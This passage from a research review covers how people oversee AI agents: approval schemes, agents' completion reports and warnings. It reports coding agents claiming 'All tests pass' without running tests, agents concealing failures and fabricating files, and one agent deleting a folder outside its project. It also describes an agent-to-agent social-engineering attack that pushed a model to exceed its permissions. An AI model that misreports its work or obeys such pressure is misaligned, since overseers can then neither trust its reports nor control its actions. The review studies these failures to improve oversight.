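Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Under per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. Under automated review, a model approved eight of the required actions in advance, and 44 people decided on the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The remaining 35 people first wrote standing rules for whether the assistant could do each of the following without asking, only after asking, or never: spend money, send or publish information, delete things, and read private information. Actions outside these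 categories ran automatically.

People with standing rules approved far more of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

| Method | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions that ran in total |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 66.8% (133 of 199) | 60.4% (148 of 245) |

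For each of the seven actions, the approval rate was highest under standing rules. For example, 15 of 31 people agreed to announce their trip publicly, compared with 7 of 34 under per-action approval. After adjustment for the action and the order, the approval rate under standing rules was 26.4 percentage points higher than under per-action approval (95% interval 14.7 to 38.1) and 20.6 points higher than under automated review (9.8 to 31.5).

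Yan attributes the weak protection to participants expressing a preference without committing to it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then said yes. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so automatically. Participants were writing general rules without knowing which cases would come up, and a flat "never" on spending would have blocked the airport ride they needed. But this can't fully explain why they chose "ask". Every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach there, yet 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask".

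This account explains why so many decisions returned to the user, but not why people then approved more than those who had written no rules. Yan says that the study can't identify the reason. People with standing rules didn't report feeling more in control than the others, which counts against a false sense of security. The mix of requests doesn't explain it either. Overreaching actions made up about 52% of the requests that people with rules saw, compared with 39% under per-action approval, which if anything should have made them more suspicious.

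The comparison of 66.8% with 40.3% also depends on which rules people chose. Anyone who had written "never" for a category didn't see those requests, so the most cautious decisions are missing from the 66.8%. That can account for only part of the gap. Even if people would have denied every overreaching action that their rules handled automatically, including those the rules allowed, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

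Recruitment was another weak point. Yan first assigned participants to the three groups at random, but then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone because it had too few usable responses. Only 16 of its 35 members came from the randomised stage. Among participants from that stage, people with standing rules blocked 25.0 percentage points fewer overreaching actions than people under per-action approval (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2), a slightly larger gap than in the full data. The methods also differed in several ways at once, the simulated day took about 11 minutes, and participants had no money or privacy at stake.

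The experiment did not test reminders, since no request mentioned the user's rule or any earlier approval, but it bears on the idea that people try to be consistent with their past choices. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle eight example actions. Participants who had answered "never" to an example were later asked to approve a matching overreaching action 56 times in total, and they approved it 24 times. Stating a refusal a few minutes earlier evidently didn't bind them. Quoting that refusal in the request might have made them more consistent. If so, reminders could raise vigilance as well as lower it, but an agent that mentions only past approvals would lose that benefit.

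### Narrower approvals

If broad rules cover too much and "ask" decides nothing in advance, users need an option in between. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) presents Conleash, a system that offers narrower versions of "Always Allow". In the paper's example, an agent asks to search for pricing data in a sales folder. "Always Allow" for the search tool would also let the agent search the user's whole home directory later. With Conleash, the user can allow searches only within the sales folder, and the system asks again if the agent tries to search elsewhere.

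Li and colleagues collected 50 work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls, and marked 291 calls that went beyond what the user had previously authorised. When they replayed the sessions, an ordinary "Always Allow" setting caught none of these calls, because it never prompts the user again. Conleash caught 278, or 95.5%. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, but it looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, not for ones outside an earlier approval. In one case, an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation.

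The comparison favours Conleash because the researchers marked the calls using the same definition of a boundary that the system enforces. A crossing is also not necessarily harmful, and many users would have approved some of the 291. Even so, telling the user "you have already allowed this" would be false in these cases, because the user had allowed the tool but not this use of it.

Sixteen people tried both Conleash's permissions and the ordinary kind. Thirteen said they normally use "Always Allow" just to make requests go away, and three said they read requests carefully. The participants chose an "Always Allow" option in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary version. Conleash then let 41.9% of the agent's calls through without a permission request. Fifteen of the 16 preferred Conleash.

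People may have been more willing to give lasting approval because it covered less. But the comparison measured which options they chose and how they rated them, not how many risky actions they stopped, so it doesn't show that they read the options more closely. Someone can still click "Always Allow" just to dismiss a request when the scope is narrow. Unlike designs that depend on attention, a narrow scope limits the damage even when the user doesn't read the request.

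Conleash could also make its reminders informative, because when it asks again it has a record of what the user allowed and how the new call differs. A reminder such as "You allowed searches in the sales folder; this one covers your home directory" points out a change that "you allowed a search earlier" would hide.

Yan suggests that a system could learn such scopes from behaviour. After a user approves several messages to one recipient, the system might propose a rule for that recipient alone and ask the user to confirm it. But the practitioners' accounts of clicking without reading suggest that a user who approved the messages out of habit may confirm the rule the same way.

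### Approval by someone else

Breast cancer screening provides large-scale evidence on other people's decisions, because in England two trained readers examine each woman's X-rays. At some centres the second reader can see what the first decided. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted a woman to return for more tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. (These estimates are for women attending their first screening.)

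When the first reader had found nothing wrong, though, second readers asked for more tests about equally often whether they could see that decision (2.32% of cases) or not (2.33%). This half of the result corresponds to "a colleague approved this", and it suggests that professionals can resist such a cue. However, the study was not an experiment. Centres differed in their practice, and the first readers' decisions differed between the two kinds of reading, which can't have been caused by whether the second reader could see them. Second readers also know that their job is to find what the first one missed, whereas someone approving an agent's email may think that their job is to keep the work moving.

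Who gave the earlier opinion may matter too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that, in 83,265 Scottish screenings, second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. "Your manager approved this" might therefore influence users more than "a colleague approved this", though deferring to someone who knows more is sometimes sensible.

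Laboratory studies have directly measured effort to test for social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for a rare target, the letter E. Merely knowing that a partner was inspecting the same images didn't reduce effort. In a second experiment, with 57 people, some participants saw marks that they believed a previous inspector had made. They spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for people who inspected first.

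People working alone took 7.6 seconds, not significantly different from the second inspectors' time, so the gap between first and second inspectors is not clear evidence of loafing. Part of it probably arose because the first inspectors tried harder, knowing that someone would see their work. In the last quarter of the task, the supposed partner marked nothing, leaving nine targets unmarked. The second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of them, people working alone found 3.2 and the first inspectors found 4.0, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

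Other experiments that Cymek reviews did find that people check less when a partner is reliable. In one, people who checked a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed an unreliable colleague did not. In another, people who were also doing two other tasks sharply reduced their own quality checks when they saw those of a reliable partner. An agent's user often has other work to do, so the second experiment may be closer to their situation.

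A machine can also do the earlier check. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others worked after a robot arm had apparently inspected the boards and marked the defects. The robot was right for most of the session and then missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.2 of the five on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3.

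Yet the two groups searched almost the same area, took similar time and reported similar effort. The students who followed the robot seem to have looked at the defects without taking them in. If approval by a colleague or an automated reviewer has the same effect, the drop in vigilance would show up only in the risky actions users let through, not in a log of the files they opened. Unlike a bare "approved", the robot also marked particular spots, which may have drawn attention away from the rest of the board.

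Participants in Yan's automated-review group were in nearly the reverse position, because they saw only approval requests for actions that a first check had failed to clear. They had been told that the assistant would handle actions that fitted the user's request and ask about those it was unsure of. Apparently they didn't take the lack of an earlier approval as a warning, since they still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, no fewer than people who had to decide on everything.

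### The nearest test of a reminder

In the closest thing to a direct test, the reminder went to an AI model rather than a person. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) studied what happens when one agent presses another to exceed its permissions. In one scenario, an agent agrees to help a second agent check a document. The second agent later asks it to release the document outside the organisation, which its user hasn't authorised. In one of the two versions compared, the request also included the line "You already agreed to help complete this workflow, so you should follow through."

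Both versions had the same permissions and the same earlier agreement on record. They differed only in whether a sentence restated that limited agreement as a general one. The receiving agent tried to take the unauthorised action 43.3% of the time without the sentence and 96.7% of the time with it.

Boots took the idea from research on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The result doesn't show that a reminder affects people as strongly. It comes from Qwen3-4B, a small model, in two fictional tasks, and the sentence contained an instruction as well as a reminder of the earlier agreement. The result is more directly relevant where a model reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, because that model may read the agent's claims about earlier approvals.

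The method would also work well with people. Two groups would go through the same session and approve the same early actions, but only one group would later see a request that mentioned those approvals. Any difference in how often the groups approved the later request would then come from the reminder rather than the history. The request would need both harmless and risky versions, because a reminder that raises approval might save time with little risk when the action is an exact repeat, but might not when the action includes a new attachment.

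A test of these reminders should include some false ones, much as Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives reviewers deliberately wrong summaries of an agent's steps and measures whether they notice. An agent can be wrong about what the user approved, or repeat a claim of approval that an attacker planted in a document. A user who has clicked "allow" 80 times that day is unlikely to recognize a false reminder without a record to check.

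## What agents say about their own work

Users need a record to check what an agent says it has done, just as they do to check a claim about an earlier approval. Many agents end a job with a completion report, a message about what they did. In the invoice example, it might read "Done! The auditor now has the summary totals." Nobody can recall the file by then, but a user who doubted the message could still open the attachment and warn the auditor. A user who believed it would move on and might look less closely at the agent's next request. Claims about finished work can also appear inside an approval request, as in "All tests pass. Shall I publish the new version?"

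Most of the evidence on agents' reports about their own work comes from real agents, mainly ones that write code. The studies described here compared the reports with what the agents had done, asked developers how they use the reports, or tested how well people found errors with the help of the reports. None of the studies varied how reassuring a report sounded.

### How much a report leaves out

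*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. The software that runs an agent logs each call automatically, so the log doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

A language model broke each completion report into separate claims. Matching rules, or the model where the rules failed, then linked each claim to at most one logged action. Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

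omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

It averaged 0.906, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

Recoverability is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model as the reader. It listed the actions that each report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list with F1, which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls when the list leaves out real actions or includes wrong ones. The average was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

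Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so "I updated all twelve test files" would count as mentioning one. Four claims could therefore cover at most 6.8% of 59 actions, however accurate they were. Recoverability is limited in a similar way. A reader who correctly listed one action for each of four claims would score 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13, close to the actual median of 0.14.

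A report that leaves out 90% of an agent's actions may still be good, because users rarely need to know about every file the agent opened, though they do need to know if it deleted one. In these sessions, 1,148 tool calls (0.3%) matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't say how many of those commands the reports mentioned, a figure that would be more useful to users than the overall share of actions reported.

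According to the abstract, neither measure depended on whether a session later needed human correction, but the results show a small link. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written (95% interval 0.6 to 2.5). That difference is too small to serve as a warning, and because nearly all reports are brief, users can't tell from a report's brevity that something went wrong.

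### Claims that the log doesn't support

A report that claims something the agent never did is more dangerous than one that leaves things out. One agent in the study reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the text of the test files without running them. Another said it had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say how common such claims are, because their method of counting them failed. They used a language model to decide whether the log supported each claim that their matching rules couldn't place. To check the model, they judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The two sets of judgements agreed only 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The model was too lenient. It classed 66 of the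 claims as supported, while they found support for 36.

Across the whole study, the method classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from this figure except that the true share is probably higher. Their hand-checked sample can't replace it, because they chose those claims to cover each kind of verdict rather than represent all claims. An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, some projects run their tests automatically whenever someone saves a change, and an agent's log might not show those runs.

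A company might use one model to check another's completion reports, but the checking model here accepted reports that a person with the same log did not. The checker came from the same family as most of the agents it was checking, which may have made it more lenient.

About a third of all the claims described an outcome, such as a fixed bug, rather than an action. These claims are the most important for users to check and the hardest to check against a log. A log may record that an agent edited a file, but it contains evidence that the edit worked only if the agent also tested it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that has no such test in the log.

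### When the report follows the plan

Before starting, an agent often writes a plan. If it then does something else, the report may describe the plan instead of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this drift as:

drift = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

C(report, plan) is the share of the reported steps that also appear in the plan in the same order, and C(report, log) is the same share for the log. Suppose an agent plans to read the settings, edit the code and run the tests. It skips the tests but reports all three steps. Every reported step is in the plan but only two of the three are in the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33.

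Drift measures how much more a report resembles the agent's plan than its log, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median drift was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But drift grew as agents departed from their plans, and was an estimated 0.77 higher when an agent carried out none of its planned steps than when it carried out all of them in order. If this is right, reports are least informative about the work when agents depart from their plans, which is when users most need them.

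Part of the pattern may come from the method. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classified steps in the plans and reports by keyword, but steps in the logs by the name of the tool or command. A keyword that led to the wrong classification in a plan would probably do the same in a report, making the two look more alike than they were. They also caution that drift doesn't show that an agent intended to mislead or that its report is wrong about the outcome.

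Some developers rely on an agent's plan even more than on its report. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described in July and August 2025 how they oversee coding agents. Several judged the work largely by the plan. One, who looked at the plan and objected to anything they didn't like, said, "I don't care what it does in between." Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as treating the plan as a faithful proxy for the agent's actual work.

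The session logs suggest that the proxy is unreliable. On average, agents didn't carry out 27.7% of their planned steps. This figure is approximate because about a fifth of the steps the model extracted from the plans weren't actually in them. Departing from a plan isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent may find a better method after reading the code. Developers were no more likely to correct the work later when the agent departed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35).

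When users decide whether to approve an agent's actions, though, the unplanned steps may be the ones that matter. In the invoice example, the agent would have planned to add up the totals and send them to the auditor. It encountered the planted instructions later, so even a careful reader of the plan would not have found them. Claude Code users, who reject 39% of plans, may therefore be giving their closest attention to a document that can't reveal this kind of problem.

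The developers took other shortcuts. One compared the agent's closing summary with the reasoning it had given along the way, and concluded that "it did the right thing based on what it said". Both texts came from the agent, so they could be consistent and still be wrong about the code. Another gave the same task to two agents and trusted the results more if they agreed. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This is risky because many programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed defects that the tests didn't cover. Developers working in an unfamiliar language sometimes had little choice but to trust the agent.

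Practice varied, and one participant insisted on reading and approving every line. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers. Interviews like these can show that a habit exists, but not how common it is or how often it causes someone to miss a mistake.

### Showing people the agent's steps

When an agent's closing summary leaves out too much, one remedy is to show users more of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

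The first study used the agent's standard display, which lists every step with screenshots and summaries. Participants found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors with large effects. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent's record listed three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held two.

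The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist showed which task requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. Participants judged whether the agent's answer to a question was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 seconds |
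| Linked summary | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist with assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

The checklist did best, but participants also spent the longest with it, and each display came with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach had seemed reasonable. "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical," one wrote. But an agent can take a sensible approach and still get a step wrong, and participants missed the most errors with the flowchart, which emphasised the approach most.

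Participants liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. For the aquarium question, such a list could include the assumption that the family lived outside Washington state, where residents pay a different price. One participant ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent "seemed to be unable to find". An ordinary summary doesn't show that a fact was missing if the agent guessed it.

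For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the standard display and linked each item to the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

| | Standard display | New display |
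|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display didn't reduce the number of wrong answers that people accepted. The whole gain came from people rejecting fewer right answers. People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds sooner on average, but with so few participants this could be due to chance.

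Confidence rose most when people were wrong. With the standard display, they were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so doubt was a useful signal to look again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The rise in confidence in wrong answers was large (0.85 standard deviations), but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The calculation also treats the 11 judgements in each group as independent, although some people probably made more than one.

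Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist's green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand but based them on the agent's account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the requirement still got a tick. The ticks looked like the result of an independent check, but they only repeated the agent's claim. Users could follow a link to the evidence, but the ticks gave them little reason to. By contrast, the screen that Hossain and colleagues tested used a separate record of the agent's calls.

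This study tested answers to questions, not approval requests, and participants lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer. It was also too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy. Even so, making an agent's account easier to read can evidently make people more comfortable with it without making them better at catching its mistakes.

### Why training may favour reassuring reports

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers use those judgements to build a reward, a score that predicts what people will approve. Further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The method works well when people can recognise a good answer, but otherwise it rewards whatever persuades them.

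An invented example shows how this could shape completion reports. An agent has fixed a bug but couldn't run the tests. Raters approve an honest report, "I couldn't run the tests, so this fix is unconfirmed", 50% of the time. They approve a false "All tests pass" 90% of the time when they don't know it is false, and never when they do. The false report therefore earns more approval on average unless raters catch it more than about 44% of the time, which would be hard for people who see only the report. False reports can be rewarded this way without anyone intending it, even if the developer wants working code and the raters want to be helpful.

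*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provided early experimental evidence, from question-answering and programming tasks, that models trained with an imperfect reward can learn to persuade human evaluators even when the models are wrong. When the researchers then rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, the models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because training hadn't rewarded good ones, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

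A company that chose between these two kinds of training by how much people liked the results might discard the more accurate model. The experiment also suggests that rewarding correct work isn't enough to produce useful reports, since users also need an explanation that helps them see why the work is correct. The experiment tested models that answered questions and wrote programs in 2024, and current agents go through different and more varied training.

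More recent research is consistent with this but not conclusive. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic models endorsed users' behaviour more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted those models over less sycophantic ones. They also cite an analysis of real conversations with Claude in which people gave favourable ratings to exchanges that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Training on such ratings would reward the behaviour that earned them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them agree more with users' mistakes, which suggests that a pleasant style can add to the problem.

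Mitchell and colleagues cite research on overstated success in which agents that couldn't complete a task concealed the failure. Some presented unsupported results, and others fabricated files or substituted a different source for one they couldn't reach. An agent that can't complete its task could produce the reassuring report a busy user hopes to see.

None of this shows that training on approvals caused the unsupported claims in the session logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say they can't tell from their data why reports drift towards the plan. Training may reward tidy accounts, or a model may use the plan as an outline when it summarises a long session. Researchers could test the effect of training directly by training two copies of the same agent, one on users' approvals and the other on outcomes checked against the log, and comparing the accuracy of their reports.

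### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write down how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). By that standard, an agent shouldn't report that tests pass if it hasn't run them, and it should say when a price is a guess.

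KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the Model Spec's new section on human oversight, models should make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring or correction. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) adds that models should make their actions legible and flag evidence that oversight isn't working. It also quotes a warning, relevant to the training problem, that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its abilities where people need them most.

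Another change may mean that users learn less about an agent's work. Users can now override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, which has moved from a root-level rule to a user-level one. A user tired of long reports may reasonably ask for fewer details without realising that an agent could take this as permission to leave out an unexpected deletion. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

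Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, similarly asks its Claude models to be exceptionally helpful while being honest, and to avoid actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". It says that when aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight.

Rules about honesty and deception clearly cover an agent's false claim that "All tests pass". They cover true but uninformative reassurance less well, because "Nearly done!" needn't deceive anyone. OpenAI's aim of strengthening people's ability to understand and choose comes closer to covering this kind of reassurance.

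According to KIberblick, OpenAI says that the models it has released "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how closely models follow the document. Those tests predate the Model Spec's October revision, so they can't measure compliance with its new wording on oversight.

The session study comes closer to measuring what agents report. Claude Code accounted for 82.9% of its sessions, and its examples show that coding agents sometimes claim to have done work that doesn't appear in their logs. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich didn't compare models or versions, so their results can't show whether Anthropic's constitution has made reports more honest. Mitchell and colleagues propose a test that could show this. A company would occasionally give its agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately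 deleted file, and record how often the agent admits that it failed.

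## Warnings, expressions of doubt and forced pauses

An agent that admits it couldn't finish a task gives the user a reason to check its work. Designers can also try to restore scrutiny by having a system express doubt, adding a warning, or making people stop and think before they accept its output. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots and other systems that give advice. One experiment tested AI plans, which are closer to approval requests, and two studies concern agents. None of these studies varied the measures in an agent's approval requests.

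### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer unaided. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and they could also follow links or search the web. The first group saw plain answers. For the second, a random half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". The third saw impersonal phrases instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI.

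First-person doubt lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal doubt changed both figures in the same direction, but not significantly. People without the AI answered 74.2% correctly, so first-person doubt roughly made up for the accuracy people lost by using an AI that was often wrong.

The formulas for sensitivity and criterion help to show how it did this, if rejecting a wrong answer counts as denying a risky action.

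| Answers | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers, in the group that saw no doubt | 33.0% | 88.5% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Plain answers, in the group that saw first-person doubt | 43.6% | 92.2% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| Doubtful answers, in the same group | 52.0% | 89.2% | 1.29 | 0.59 |

Within the second group, doubtful phrases made people more likely to reject an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers attached the phrases to right and wrong answers alike, so people couldn't use them to identify the wrong ones. Yet this group judged even the plain answers better than the first group, which never saw any doubt. Seeing a few doubtful answers may have reminded people that the system made mistakes. They reported searching the web for 34.1% of doubtful answers and 23.0% of plain ones, compared with 19.1% in the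 first group, though the overall difference between the groups was not significant. The figures in the table come from separate statistical models, so they are rough.

People who saw first-person doubt rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people who saw plain answers. Impersonal doubt did not cause this drop. It also had less effect on participants' decisions, possibly because they were less likely to attribute it to the system's own limitations.

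Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues' participants still agreed with 73.4% of answers that expressed first-person doubt, perhaps because a detailed answer with links followed the expression of doubt.

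The stated reason for doubt also matters. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) found that people relied less on AI predictions that came with a statement of uncertainty, and that reliance fell more when the stated reason was randomness in the data than when it was a gap in the system's knowledge. This would be unfortunate if it also holds for agents, because users can do nothing about randomness but can often fill a gap in what the agent knows, such as whether the auditor should receive raw invoice rows.

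### Checking the explanation or the source

Expressions of doubt are most useful when they lead to a check that could reveal a mistake. Asisof, Sou and Nißen argue in *Keeping Agents Honest* (2026) that cues such as "I'm not sure…" motivate people to verify what an agent tells them. They studied how people verify this information in an online experiment with 196 participants and a field study with 145. Users who verified what the agent told them through its explanation found the process more seamless than those who checked information sources, but reported lower trust and reliance.

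The difference in trust may arise because a source is separate from the agent, while an explanation comes from the same agent that has just expressed doubt. If a source confirms the answer, the user has good grounds to rely on that answer. Even a good explanation leaves the user depending on the agent, and a poor one may reveal further problems. If users chose how to check, the two groups may also have differed from the start, because people who already trusted the agent less may have been more likely to question its reasoning. Reports of trust don't show which of these reasons is correct.

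Trust is a problem only when the answer is wrong, so measures of trust alone don't show whether people made better decisions. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, comes closer to measuring decision quality. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

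A person who merely sees an explanation may take it as a sign of competence, whereas someone who reads it because of a doubt is more likely to notice an inconsistency. This difference could explain why Asisof and colleagues found lower trust among people who used explanations. In the invoice example, asking the agent why it wants to send report.csv would be the seamless check, but the user would have to open the file to see the raw rows.

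Showing users more detail about a system's doubts can discourage them from checking its answers elsewhere. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, some saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a control group saw no uncertainty information.

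The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step didn't increase agreement, but people who saw them searched the web and opened links less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The detailed scores may have felt like a check somebody had already done, much as the green ticks did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of a web agent. The displays also differed in form (a bar, a diagram and coloured text), so the amount of detail may not be the only cause.

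### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they see or accept its advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out another diagnosis before settling on one. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions of cognitive forcing with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

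In one version, the AI's suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button. In another, participants made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In a third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image. Two ordinary designs, used for comparison, showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

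When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with cognitive forcing. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI, so forcing reversed less than half of the drop in correct choices caused by the AI's mistakes. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly from one another. For the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference.

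Forcing also made no difference to overall performance. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without, so the gain when suggestions were bad may have been partly offset by worse performance when they were good.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). The average difference in how much they liked the two was small and not significant. Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for this is mainly a correlation between liking or trusting the system more and doing worse when it was wrong.

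They also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of full decisions that were correct rose from 2% to 11% among those people and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups improved by about the same amount at picking the ingredient, so the difference in benefit is less clear than these figures suggest.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to an approval request in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Participants judged whether the work was ready, completed an exercise and then judged the work again.

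One group chose a step in the plan and named an assumption the AI had made. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Naming an assumption reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that combining the exercises may not help and could be harmful. Users thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so their preferences would have been a poor guide to which one to use.

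An exercise like this could make a user ask why the agent assumes that the auditor needs every invoice row. But participants had more reason to look for faults than most people approving an agent's action, because they had to write feedback and could earn a bonus for doing it well. They also didn't have to delay their own work to complete the exercise.

### Disclaimers and other aids

A disclaimer requires much less of people. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a disclaimer with two other aids in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer.

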